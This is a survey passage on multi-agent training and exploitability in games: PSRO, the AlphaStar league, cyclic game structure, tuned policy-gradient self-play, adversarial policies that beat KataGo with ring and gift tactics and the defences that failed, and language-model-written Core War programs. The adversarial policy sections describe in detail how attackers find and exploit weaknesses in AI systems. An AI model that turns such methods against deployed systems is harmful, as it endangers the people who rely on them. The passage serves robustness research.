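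A new policy can also overfit to the meta-strategy. An equilibrium may give many stored policies zero probability, so the new policy gets no practice in the situations that only those policies create. If the game has several equilibria, the new policy can become tuned to one of them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every stored policy a minimum probability of selection.

Training each best response from scratch is slow, so the laser tag experiments used a parallel version that fixes the number of levels in advance and trains them all at once, each against policies from its own level and below. With ten levels, the loss on the largest map fell from 72 to 15 per cent. With five it fell to 16 per cent, and with three to 25 per cent. But agents trained this way earned less with their own partners on two of the three laser tag maps, and 17 per cent less in pathfind, where there had been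 hardly any overfitting to begin with.

In Leduc poker, PSRO and its parallel version reduced NashConv faster at first than neural fictitious self-play, but neural fictitious self-play ended with a lower NashConv. The PSRO policies, however, won more from fixed opponents. This resembles the trade-off in restricted Nash responses, except that here nobody chose the balance in advance.

### The AlphaStar league

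StarCraft II is a far larger test of population training. In this real-time strategy game, players gather resources, build armies and see only part of the map, and an agent has about 10^26 possible actions at each step. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaStar, which DeepMind first trained to imitate 971,000 recorded human games and then improved by reinforcement learning in a league of agents. The league regularly stored frozen copies of its agents as new players, and had three kinds of agent:

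- Main agents are the ones meant to play well. They spent 35 per cent of their games on self-play, meaning games among the current main agents, and 50 per cent on past players of every kind. The other 15 per cent went to old main agents they could no longer beat and to past main exploiters.
- Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents. The league stored a copy once it beat all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or after a time limit, and then reset the exploiter to the human-imitating policy.
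- League exploiters look for weaknesses that every player in the league shares. They trained against all past players, and the league sometimes reset them too after storing a copy.

StarCraft has three playable races. For each, the researchers trained one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. Training took 44 days and produced almost 900 players.

The exploiters deliberately overfit to a disclosed opponent, the same behavior that ruined the poker counter-strategies. They can play a current copy of that opponent as often as they like, and it doesn't matter if they lose to everyone else. Their discoveries are useful only because the main agents then have to train against them.

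But with equal weights, a stored exploiter that wins every time would supply only about one training game in 900. Vinyals and colleagues therefore used prioritized fictitious self-play, in which agent A meets stored player B with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C])

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents C. The usual choice was f(x) = (1 − x)^p, with a larger p concentrating play on the hardest opponents. Suppose p is 2 and there are three stored players, whom A beats in 100, 90 and 50 per cent of games. Their weights are 0, 0.01 and 0.25, so A never meets the player it always beats, and meets the one it beats half the time in 96 per cent of games. This pushes the agent towards beating everyone, whereas equal weights reward a high average that may hide a few certain losses. Against opponents who are much too strong, an agent may learn nothing, so main exploiters and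 struggling main agents used f(x) = x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of about the same strength.

The researchers compared ways of choosing opponents in smaller experiments on one map, with one race and only main agents. They measured Elo, a rating based on match results, and the lowest win rate against any past version of the agent, averaged over training.

| Opponents during training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
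| --- | --- | --- |
| Current version (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | about 70% |
| Past versions, hardest favoured | 1,273 | about 70% |
| Half self-play, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | about 70% |

Agents trained by self-play alone were rated almost as high as those trained by the best method, so a tournament would hardly have distinguished them. But the self-play agents forgot how to beat some of their predecessors. Training against all past versions equally prevented most of this forgetting, but it slowed learning so much that the agent was rated nearly 400 points lower.

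Adding main exploiters to the best method raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The effect on the league as a whole was larger. Vinyals and colleagues measured how exploitable the leagues were by playing their equilibrium mixtures of players against each other. The score rose from 6 per cent with main agents only to 35 per cent with main exploiters and 62 per cent with both kinds of exploiter.

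The league contained around 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only around 200 made up entirely of main agents. Each player in a cycle had to beat the next in at least 70 per cent of games. Part of the difference arose because three exploiters were in training for every main agent. New main agents consistently beat old ones. The main agents also improved against held-out opponents, which the researchers had trained separately to follow 17 chosen strategies, such as early flying units.

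On the public StarCraft server, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. It played under anonymous accounts against people who didn't know what they were facing, and the researchers halted an earlier round of testing after 50 games because players had worked out which account was AlphaStar's. Vinyals and colleagues point out that such matches don't measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be if someone could play it repeatedly. The main exploiters could play it repeatedly, and the league stored them whenever they learned to win.

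### Why cycles are commonest at middling skill

The rarity of cycles among AlphaStar's strongest players fits a wider theory about games. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) separates a game's payoffs into a transitive part, in which better players beat worse ones, and a cyclic part. The paper's disc game is purely cyclic. Each policy is a point in a disc, and v = (v₁, v₂) earns v₁w₂ − v₂w₁ against w. Every point except the centre beats the points on one side of the line through it and the centre, and loses to those on the other, so the game is a continuous version of rock-paper-scissors. Because no point is simply better than another, training a stronger agent has no obvious meaning in this game.

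For such games they proposed a version of PSRO that trains each policy in the current equilibrium only against the stored policies it beats or ties with. AlphaStar does nearly the opposite, preferring opponents that beat the agent. The method is meant to extend what each policy already does well, so that the population covers more of the game. In the disc game, this pushes the policies outwards, whereas training them to lose less draws them inwards and makes the population less varied. If one policy beats all the others, the method becomes self-play against that policy.

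Most games that people play for fun have both parts. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that cycles are rare among the very best and very worst policies and most common in between. If height stands for skill and width for the amount of cycling, the game has the shape of a spinning top. Few policies can beat nearly all others, and few lose to all others, but a great many have middling skill.

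"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that long cycles exist by using players who agree to lose on purpose. If each player can send n bits of information through its moves while both can still win or lose, 2ⁿ policies can each be assigned a number. Every policy uses its opening moves to signal its number and read its opponent's, then looks up the pair in a shared table that names the winner, and the other player deliberately loses. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a single cycle through every policy. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 such policies. In Go, each player can signal through the order in which it fills its own half of the board, which gives at least 1,000 bits and a cycle of at least 2^1000 policies. Rock-paper-scissors allows none, because the first move ends the game.

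Policies that throw games on instruction have middling results by design, and no serious player would use them. The proof therefore establishes that enormous cycles exist, but not that policies people might actually train form a spinning top. To test that, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 agents per game, using search programs of varying depth with different random seeds, along with some programs that tried to lose. They then grouped the agents as follows:

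1. Find the Nash equilibrium of the game in which a player's move is to choose one of the agents.
2. Put every agent that the equilibrium uses into the top group.
3. Remove that group and repeat with the agents left over.

A large group means that many agents of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The groups were largest at middling strength in all the real games tested, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board. In Blotto, a game theorists' exercise in dividing troops among battlefields, the groups instead kept growing as agents got stronger.

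This grouping helps to explain why populations work. If a population contains a whole group, any new policy that beats every member must belong to a higher group. Otherwise it would have been a candidate when that group's equilibrium was found, and no candidate can beat the equilibrium. A population smaller than the group gives no such guarantee, because a new policy may beat all its members and still be no better overall. In simulations that always chose the weakest new policy able to beat the population on average, small populations cycled. Above a critical size, nearly all populations reached the strongest policies, though in the disc game no population was large enough.

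The theory also suggests that a stronger starting point reduces the population size needed, which may be part of why imitating humans helped AlphaStar so much. The evidence for the shape depends on how researchers sample policies, though, and search programs with different random seeds are an unusual sample. *JiangJun* (2023) examined human play instead, and found that cycles were again strongest at middling ratings in more than 10,000 online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Rating systems usually place most players in the middle, so some of that pattern may arise because there are more players there to form cycles.

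A narrow top also doesn't mean that strong policies are safe from exploitation, because the samples contain no agents trained to beat one particular strong player. The AlphaZero-style Go agent in the first section beat established programs but lost to an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

### Can ordinary self-play do as well?

PSRO and related methods rest partly on the belief that ordinary self-play fails in games with hidden information. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) challenged that belief. Policy-gradient methods adjust a neural network's parameters to raise its expected reward, and the best-known is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Earlier papers had typically included PPO only as a baseline that performed badly, and Rudolph and colleagues suspected that it had been badly tuned.

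Their reasoning starts from magnetic mirror descent, a policy-gradient method that had already done well in these games. At each update it chooses the policy π that maximizes

E[q(A)] − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, πₜ)

Here q(A) is the value of action A, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The second term pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy ρ, usually the uniform one. The third keeps it close to the current policy πₜ, so no update is too large. PPO has a version of each term, including an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness.

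In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to the earlier mixture of 0.5 rock, 0.3 paper and 0.2 scissors was to play paper every time. With the pull towards uniform play set at α = 1 and no limit on the size of the update, the new policy plays paper only 44 per cent of the time. The opponent's reply plays scissors 38 per cent of the time, and further replies spiral in towards one third for each move. If α is below about 0.58, the replies overshoot and the cycle returns, so limiting the size of each update matters too.

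To test their suspicion, Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability for five games: a version of Liar's Dice, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see the opponent's moves. These games have between 6 and 27 million distinct decision situations, compared with 936 in Leduc. The researchers compared seven algorithms:

- PPO, magnetic mirror descent and a third standard policy-gradient method, phasic policy gradient
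- neural fictitious self-play
- PSRO
- ESCHER, based on counterfactual regret minimization, the leading family of methods for solving poker
- R-NaD, a more specialized regularized method that DeepMind had used for the board game Stratego

For each algorithm and game, the researchers tried 50 settings with three random seeds, then ran the best five settings with ten new seeds. The 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 evaluation runs, each of 10 million steps, took more than 345,000 processor-hours.

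The three standard policy-gradient methods did best and were about equal. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD matched them in a few cases, while PSRO and ESCHER were mostly far behind. On the scale used, an exploitability of 1 means a best response wins every game from both seats. In the four board games, the median PSRO setting scored between 0.99 and 1, and even the tenth-percentile setting scored between 0.72 and 0.80. Magnetic mirror descent scored about 0.14 in one version of tic-tac-toe and about 0.20 in one version of Hex. The ranking was similar in head-to-head matches.

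The best average results came with entropy bonus coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, much larger than the defaults in seven popular software libraries, which range from 0 to 0.01. Anyone testing PPO with those defaults could easily have concluded that self-play doesn't work.

PSRO's poor results have several possible causes. Its ten million steps must cover every best response it trains. When Rudolph and colleagues allowed up to 20 times more training per response, the results got worse, presumably because fewer rounds fitted into the budget. This family of methods can also do poorly without neural networks. Fictitious play with exact best responses still had an exploitability between 0.10 and 0.29 in three of the board games after 512 rounds, while the best variants of counterfactual regret minimization were below 0.001. In the ordinary version of hidden-move Hex, several PSRO settings did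 find an exact equilibrium on some seeds. The first player in that game has a sequence of moves that always wins, so a single policy is enough and no mixture is needed.

The comparison is weaker evidence against population training than it appears. It tested only the original PSRO, although dozens of variants exist. PSRO's best responses also came from DQN, an older method that learns the values of actions, so the experiment changed the learning method as well as the choice of opponents. A version of PSRO that trained its responses with well-tuned PPO might have done better. Rudolph and colleagues stress that four of their five games are similar, that more training might change the ranking, and that they have not shown their hypothesis to be true.

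AlphaStar's experiments suggest that regularization and populations can complement each other. Training penalized its agents when their action probabilities departed from those of the human-imitating policy, much like the pull towards ρ. In the smaller experiments, adding this penalty raised Elo from 1,020 to 1,400, a larger gain than the two kinds of exploiter together produced later. But the exploiters still helped with the penalty in place.

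Work in 2026 has strengthened the case for policy gradients without settling the comparison. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, tuned several policy-gradient methods on three of the same games and beat the results of Rudolph and colleagues, whose paper Farina had co-written. They then introduced a method that cut exploitability by more than a further 15 per cent. Equilibrium policies in these games must play at random, and a player's own later random choices add noise to any estimate of how good an earlier action was. The new method averages over those later choices instead of relying on the ones that happened to occur. It also beat the no-limit hold'em program Slumbot by 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand over a million hands. The poker competitions suggest that such a win is weak evidence of low exploitability,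 and the tests on the three smaller games included no population method.

*EMAgnet* (2026) replaces the uniform reference policy with a moving average of the network's own parameters. The change lowered exploitability in every game tested except a biased form of rock-paper-scissors, where the difference was not statistically significant. The moving average retains some information about past policies, as fictitious play does, but without storing a population. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends policy-gradient self-play to a real-time strategy game, which is closer to StarCraft than hidden-move tic-tac-toe is.

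Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Simulation-Free PSRO* that simulating games takes up most of PSRO's running time. Their method skips this step and keeps only a limited window of policies, which also reduced exploitability compared with earlier methods of this kind. Faster rounds would help with one of PSRO's main handicaps in the 2025 comparison.

StarCraft is also difficult because a player may need thousands of well-chosen actions before a new plan brings any benefit, and none of the five games in that comparison has this feature. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) added it to Kuhn poker, a three-card game, and the bidding game Goofspiel by making agents walk across a grid to carry out each move. Regularized PPO reached lower exploitability on the same budget when some training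 games began from positions in recorded play.

This shortcut can introduce a new kind of overfitting. The hidden cards in a recorded position depend on how the recorded players behaved, so an agent that starts there may learn to play against their habits instead of finding an equilibrium. Lanier and colleagues reduced the problem by telling the agent which kind of start each game had, then testing it as if every game had begun normally.

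## Go: beating a fixed superhuman program that the attacker can query

AlphaStar's exploiters trained against copies of the main agents so that the main agents could learn from losing. An outsider with a copy of a finished program can train an exploiter in much the same way, but the program doesn't learn from its losses. In Go, researchers have used this method to train policies that beat a program far stronger than any human but lose to ordinary amateurs.

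The method comes from work on simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) froze policies that another team had trained by self-play for two-player contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. Their attacker could observe what the frozen policy, the victim, did in any situation, but could not see its network's learned weights. They trained the attacker with PPO for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of the number used to train the victims.

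In one contest, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The normal blocker won 47 per cent of games, while the attacking blocker won 86 per cent without standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner, whose network takes the opponent's joint positions as input, moved badly in response. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 per cent of games against the attacker but did worse than before against the normal blocker. Unfamiliar behavior alone was not enough to beat the runner, since a blocker that exerted no force won less than 1 per cent of games.

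Gleave and colleagues called such attackers adversarial policies. Further training protected a victim against a particular attacker, but a new attacker then beat it by physically getting in its way. These victims played below human level, so they may have lost only because they lacked skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested that possibility on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

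### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board wins. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo combines a neural network with search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and estimates the chance of winning. The search uses these outputs to look ahead, and its size is measured in visits per move. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best humans.

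Wang and colleagues gave their attacker grey-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the weights. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least this much access. During games, the attacker could only make legal moves.

KataGo itself learned by self-play, from the moves of both sides. Wang and colleagues changed this in three ways:

- The attacker played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it. They call this victim-play.
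- In self-play, the search predicts the opponent's replies with the player's own network. The attacker's search used KataGo's network for KataGo's replies. It ignored KataGo's search, because simulating that as well would have multiplied the cost by the number of visits.
- The attacker started from random weights and would have lost almost every game against the full program. It therefore began with early versions of KataGo, which the developers had published, and moved on to stronger versions and then to more search as its win rate rose.

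The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under computer scoring rules. Timbers and colleagues had found a similar exploit in their AlphaZero-style agent. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

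They trained a second attacker against the patched program. It found a weakness that had nothing to do with scoring, and it also beat the original, unpatched KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

The attacker used 600 visits throughout, and more visits did not help it. Search clearly protects KataGo somewhat, although the last two figures are uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way. But KataGo still lost most of its games at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

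Wang and colleagues put the compute used to train this attacker at 14 per cent of KataGo's. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later estimated 10 per cent in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* That is a lot of compute for a hobbyist, but far less than training a stronger Go program would take.

### Why rings of stones defeat the program

The attacker forms a small group and lets KataGo surround it, as the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, explains. The attacker then surrounds KataGo's stones, which form a closed ring with enemy stones both inside and outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

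David Wu, KataGo's developer, has suggested that the network learned a way of counting the empty points next to a group that works for branching shapes but fails when the stones form a loop. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post, discusses this theory. Wang and colleagues found some support for it by comparing positions that differed only in whether a single stone closed the loop. A few channels in layer 26 of the network responded very differently to the two positions, while earlier layers showed no comparable difference.

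Two other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the attacker's search was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's, and a policy this weak should lose every game against such programs.

Human players transferred the attack much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacker's game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs. The LessWrong post advises players to start filling the empty points around the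 ring even if they appear to be losing the race to capture, because the program usually plays elsewhere.

The three players form a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. The attacker is about as overfitted to KataGo as a policy can be. Its wins also show that KataGo was exploitable. If the players take each color equally often, two perfect players would each win half their games, so the attacker's win rate of 97.3 per cent means that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50.

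This cycle complicates the spinning-top theory that cycles are rare among the strongest policies. Applied to only these three players, Czarnecki and colleagues' grouping method would put KataGo and the amateur in the same group. The theory may still describe policies that people train to play well in general, but an attacker can search for policies outside that set.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions from the attack. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks, and it began to win again.

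Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on later networks and added two defences of their own. In the table, the training compute for each attacker includes the compute used to train any earlier attacker it started from.

| Network attacked | Weakness used | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost, relative to the network's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 47% at 4,096 visits | 13% |
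| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| The same network, separate attacker | Ring | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

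The gift attack was new. To encourage exploration, Tseng and colleagues started this attacker from an early version of the original that had not yet learned to use rings. It sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly offers two stones. The attacker takes them, and KataGo cannot recapture because Go forbids repeating an earlier position. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a shorter account of the research, explains that the attacker can then rescue a group that had seemed lost. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks on the December network to the training data, but another attacker beat the May network with a larger, oblong ring.

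The second defence repeated the contest for nine rounds. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo with 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest in self-play, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, each new version of KataGo soon beat the attacker it had trained against more than 95 per cent of the time. It generally beat earlier attackers too, and old attacks did not become effective again. But the attackers kept finding new variations of the ring, changing its size, its position and the stones inside it. These differences barely matter to a human, but KataGo's defence against one variation did not carry over reliably to the next.

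This defence also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended original beat the network from the final round in 66 per cent of games.

The range of attacks may be narrow partly because each attacker started from the previous one, whereas AlphaStar's main exploiters went back to a human-imitating policy after each success. This can't be the whole explanation, because the separate attacker in the table started from the version that had not yet learned to use rings and still learned to use them.

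The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might have trouble recognizing a large loop, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer from scratch by self-play, and with 32,768 visits it reached roughly the level of top humans. The original attacker, with no further training, won 2.5 per cent of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won most games even when the transformer used 65,536 visits.

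This result rules out convolution as the sole cause, although a much deeper transformer might still do better. It is weaker evidence that such programs can be attacked with little compute, because the additional training alone took about 73 per cent as much compute as training the transformer.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the vulnerability. A network that only plays opponents that choose moves exactly as it does has little incentive to explore unusual positions, and both sides can keep making the same mistake indefinitely. They suggest PSRO and similar methods as possible remedies but did not test them.

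### What a failed attack can show

A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so an attack may fail just because the attacker was badly trained. In the nine-round experiment, the separate attacker stopped improving with a win rate of 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. If Tseng and colleagues had trained no other attacker, they might have concluded that search made the network safe. The ninth attacker won 59 per cent of games against the same network with the same amount of search.

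Three of the earlier versions of KataGo had also seemed relatively safe because the attackers trained against them did poorly, but the ninth attacker beat all three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that these versions were no more robust than the final one, and that the original attackers had got stuck during training.

In the 2022 version of their work, Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter that won about 20 per cent of games against one AlphaZero-style Go agent and about 40 per cent against another. They then trained it in stages, starting against an agent with almost no search and gradually increasing the search to full strength, and its win rate rose to around 90 per cent. The agents had not changed, so the earlier figures had greatly understated how exploitable they were. The comparison between the agents is also doubtful, since the difference between 20 and 40 per cent may have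 come from the exploiter's training.

In chess, an early version of the exploiter beat an AlphaZero-style agent that had trained for 50,000 steps, but failed against versions that had trained for 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues attributed the failure to a lack of feedback, because an exploiter that never wins has nothing to learn from. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the stronger versions had similar weaknesses.

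Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the least computing needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games while using no more computing per move than the victim. For a win rate of 50 per cent, this amount cannot exceed the computing needed to train the victim, because an attacker could repeat that training and win half its games on average. Each successful attack lowers the known upper bound, but nobody can establish a lower bound by experiment, because a method that needs less computing might always exist.

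They also use a standard that doesn't require estimating the best possible attack. A program is human-robust if no opponent can make it commit game-losing blunders that a competent human would avoid. None of the defended networks meets this standard, because amateurs can almost always avoid the errors that all these attacks cause.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The May 2024 network appears to be the latest version of KataGo against which anyone has published a newly trained attack. In 2026 KataGo released networks based on transformers. *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, from the online Go review service AI Sensei, reports that these networks analyze games significantly better with the same amount of search and misread complicated fights less often. The report concerns ordinary play.

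It is not yet known whether the new networks still misjudge rings, as Tseng and colleagues' transformer did. *ResTNet* (2024) combined transformer and convolutional layers, which cut the original attacker's success rate from 70 to 24 per cent in a set of 24 games with ring patterns. But KataGo's first defence had reduced the same attacker's success rate to zero, and further training of the attacker soon restored it. A serious test would therefore require an attacker trained against the new networks.

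KataGo's strength in ordinary play is not in doubt. When Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, played an official match against it in 2026, he received a two-stone handicap and extra time to make the chances roughly equal, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). Pelrine had beaten an earlier version of KataGo after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

### Does the worst case matter?

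Many KataGo users could reasonably ignore these weaknesses, because they want a practice partner or an analyst, and neither use involves an opponent trying to exploit the program. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weaknesses before, although many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. Exploitability is also a poor guide to ordinary skill. Timbers and colleagues accept part of this argument, agreeing that developers can reasonably give more weight to a program's usual results if opponents have little opportunity to probe it.

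A program's usual results depend on its usual opponents, and publishing an attack can change who those opponents are. Suppose a program wins every ordinary game, and then one opponent in ten adopts an attack that wins 97 per cent of the time. The program's overall win rate falls to about 90 per cent, although its policy hasn't changed. If opponents can choose when to play, or play for money, attackers will probably account for far more than a tenth of the games.

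Limited access may not offer much protection either. Pelrine learned the attack from game records alone, and it worked against programs that the attacker had never trained on. Someone could therefore develop an attack on a public program and use it against a private one with the same weakness. Wang and colleagues are more concerned about automated trading and self-driving vehicles than about Go. Freezing a model gives an attacker a fixed target, but Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems usually freeze a model after testing it so that further training can't introduce new faults.

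## Core War: programs evolved against one opponent or against all earlier ones

The attackers trained against KataGo beat a superhuman program but lost to amateurs. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in short programs that a language model wrote for Core War, a 1984 game also used in the CodeClash tournaments between language models. They then tried to correct it by making each new program fight the earlier ones as well.

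Players of Core War write programs called warriors in Redcode, a language similar to assembly code. A simulator loads the programs at random places in a circular memory of 8,000 addresses, each holding one instruction, and runs them in turn, one instruction at a time. A process (a running thread of a program) stops when it reaches a DAT instruction, and a program loses when it has no processes left. Code and data share the same memory, so a program can overwrite its opponents or itself. Common tactics are scattering DATs through the memory, copying the program many times, and scanning for opponents before attacking.

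### The Digital Red Queen algorithm

The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. The algorithm works like this:

1. Start with one program, written by a person or by the language model.
2. Search for a program that scores as highly as possible in a battle against all the earlier champions at once.
3. Freeze the best program found, add it to the list of champions and return to step 2.

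The search in step 2 uses MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into a grid by their behavior. One axis is the number of processes a program starts, and the other is how much of the memory it uses. The search repeatedly picks a program from the grid, has the language model modify it, and runs the new version in the simulator. It stores the new version in the matching cell if that cell is empty, and otherwise keeps the better of the two programs. An unusual program can therefore survive long enough to lead to a better one. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, the search found weaker programs, especially in later rounds.

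The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, received a short Redcode manual and the program to modify, but no battle results and no opponent's code. The opponents were disclosed only in that the search could run fixed copies of them. The model mainly contributed knowledge of how to write code, which mattered because most random changes to a Redcode program break it.

A battle between N programs distributes N points evenly over its time steps. At each step, the programs still alive share that step's points equally. In a duel, which is a battle between two programs, each scores 1 if both survive. If one destroys the other a quarter of the way through, the winner scores 1.75 and the loser 0.25. A program defeats another if its average score is higher over 20 duels with different starting positions. In larger battles, a program can score well just by surviving while its opponents fight one another.

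*Digital Red Queen*, Sakana AI's summary of its research with MIT, describes the algorithm as a minimal version of earlier self-play methods. Like fictitious play, the algorithm responds to all earlier policies. It also stores past policies, as PSRO does, but doesn't compute a meta-strategy.

### Specialists trained against one program

In their first experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran a single round against each of 294 human-written programs, with 1,000 search steps per opponent, to produce programs specialized against each one. Of the human programs, 89.1 per cent lost to at least one of these specialists, and 96.3 per cent lost or tied. But the average specialist defeated or tied with only 27.9 per cent of the human programs.

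Without any search, a program from the language model defeated 1.7 per cent of the human programs on average, and the best-of-eight method produced programs that together defeated 22.1 per cent. (Eight average programs could defeat at most 13.6 per cent between them, so either these eight were better than average or the researchers drew a new eight for each opponent.)

The collective figure counts a human program as beaten if any specialist beats it, so it includes each specialist's wins against the opponent it trained against. The individual figure comes from testing each specialist against all 294 opponents, 293 of which it never met in training. If training against one opponent had made the specialists good players in general, the two figures would have been much closer. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the specialists are brittle and probably overfit.

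The gap of 68 percentage points overstates the overfitting, because a collective figure grows with the number of programs even if none of them is tuned to a particular opponent. If 294 programs each beat a random 27.9 per cent of opponents, together they would almost certainly beat every opponent. A better measure would compare each specialist's result against its own training opponent with its average against the other 293. The published figures give only an upper limit on that difference. Eleven of the human programs defeated every specialist, so at least 11 specialists lost to their own training opponents. The average against the other opponents was at least 27.6 per cent, so the difference was at most 69 points and may have been much smaller.

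### A longer list of opponents

Kumar and colleagues then ran the algorithm for many rounds from 96 different human programs. They varied the history length K, the number of recent champions each new program had to fight. They measured a champion's generality as the share of 317 human programs it defeated or tied in duels. Apart from the starting program, the search never trained against human programs.

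Average generality rose over the rounds at every history length. One champion, which the researchers chose as an example of a strong program, defeated 80 per cent of the human-written programs and tied with another 4 per cent.

They also counted three-way cycles among the champions. Raising K from 1 to 10 reduced the total across all runs by 77 per cent.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why a longer history might help, and why it might not be enough. Suppose each new move is the best response to the last two moves, weighted equally. Starting from rock, play goes rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, rock, and then repeats. This cycle is six moves long, compared with three when K is 1. With any fixed K, play must eventually repeat, because there are finitely many possible recent histories. It can't settle on one move, because no move is a best response to itself.

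K acts as a population size, so Czarnecki and colleagues' condition for populations applies here too. The stored champions need to include a whole group of programs of similar strength. Nobody knows how large these groups are in Core War, but they probably contain far more than ten programs, since each program can have up to 100 instructions.

The objective itself also partly explains the fall in cycles. With a full history, each round searches for a program that does well against every earlier champion. If every new champion beat all the earlier ones, the champions could not form cycles, but an outside program could still beat the newest champion and lose to an older one. The number of cycles would also fall if more duels ended in ties, as they might between similar programs.

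Fewer cycles also do not show that the champions are close to equilibrium. The guarantee for fictitious play covers only the average of all past moves, but Kumar and colleagues evaluate each champion alone.

### What K changes besides stability

When K is 1, the search optimizes a program for duels with one opponent, whereas when K is 10, it optimizes for battles in which up to 11 programs share the memory. Training against ten different opponents would probably produce more general programs even in a game without cycles. But generality also rose when K was 1, so a larger K can't be the whole explanation.

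Additional search may explain part of the difference between the two methods. Each round starts with all the earlier champions in the grid, so a late champion builds on many more search steps than an early one. A single-opponent run with the same total number of steps would measure this effect. A run against ten unrelated, fixed programs would test whether the opponents need to be past champions or just varied.

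### Similar behavior, different code

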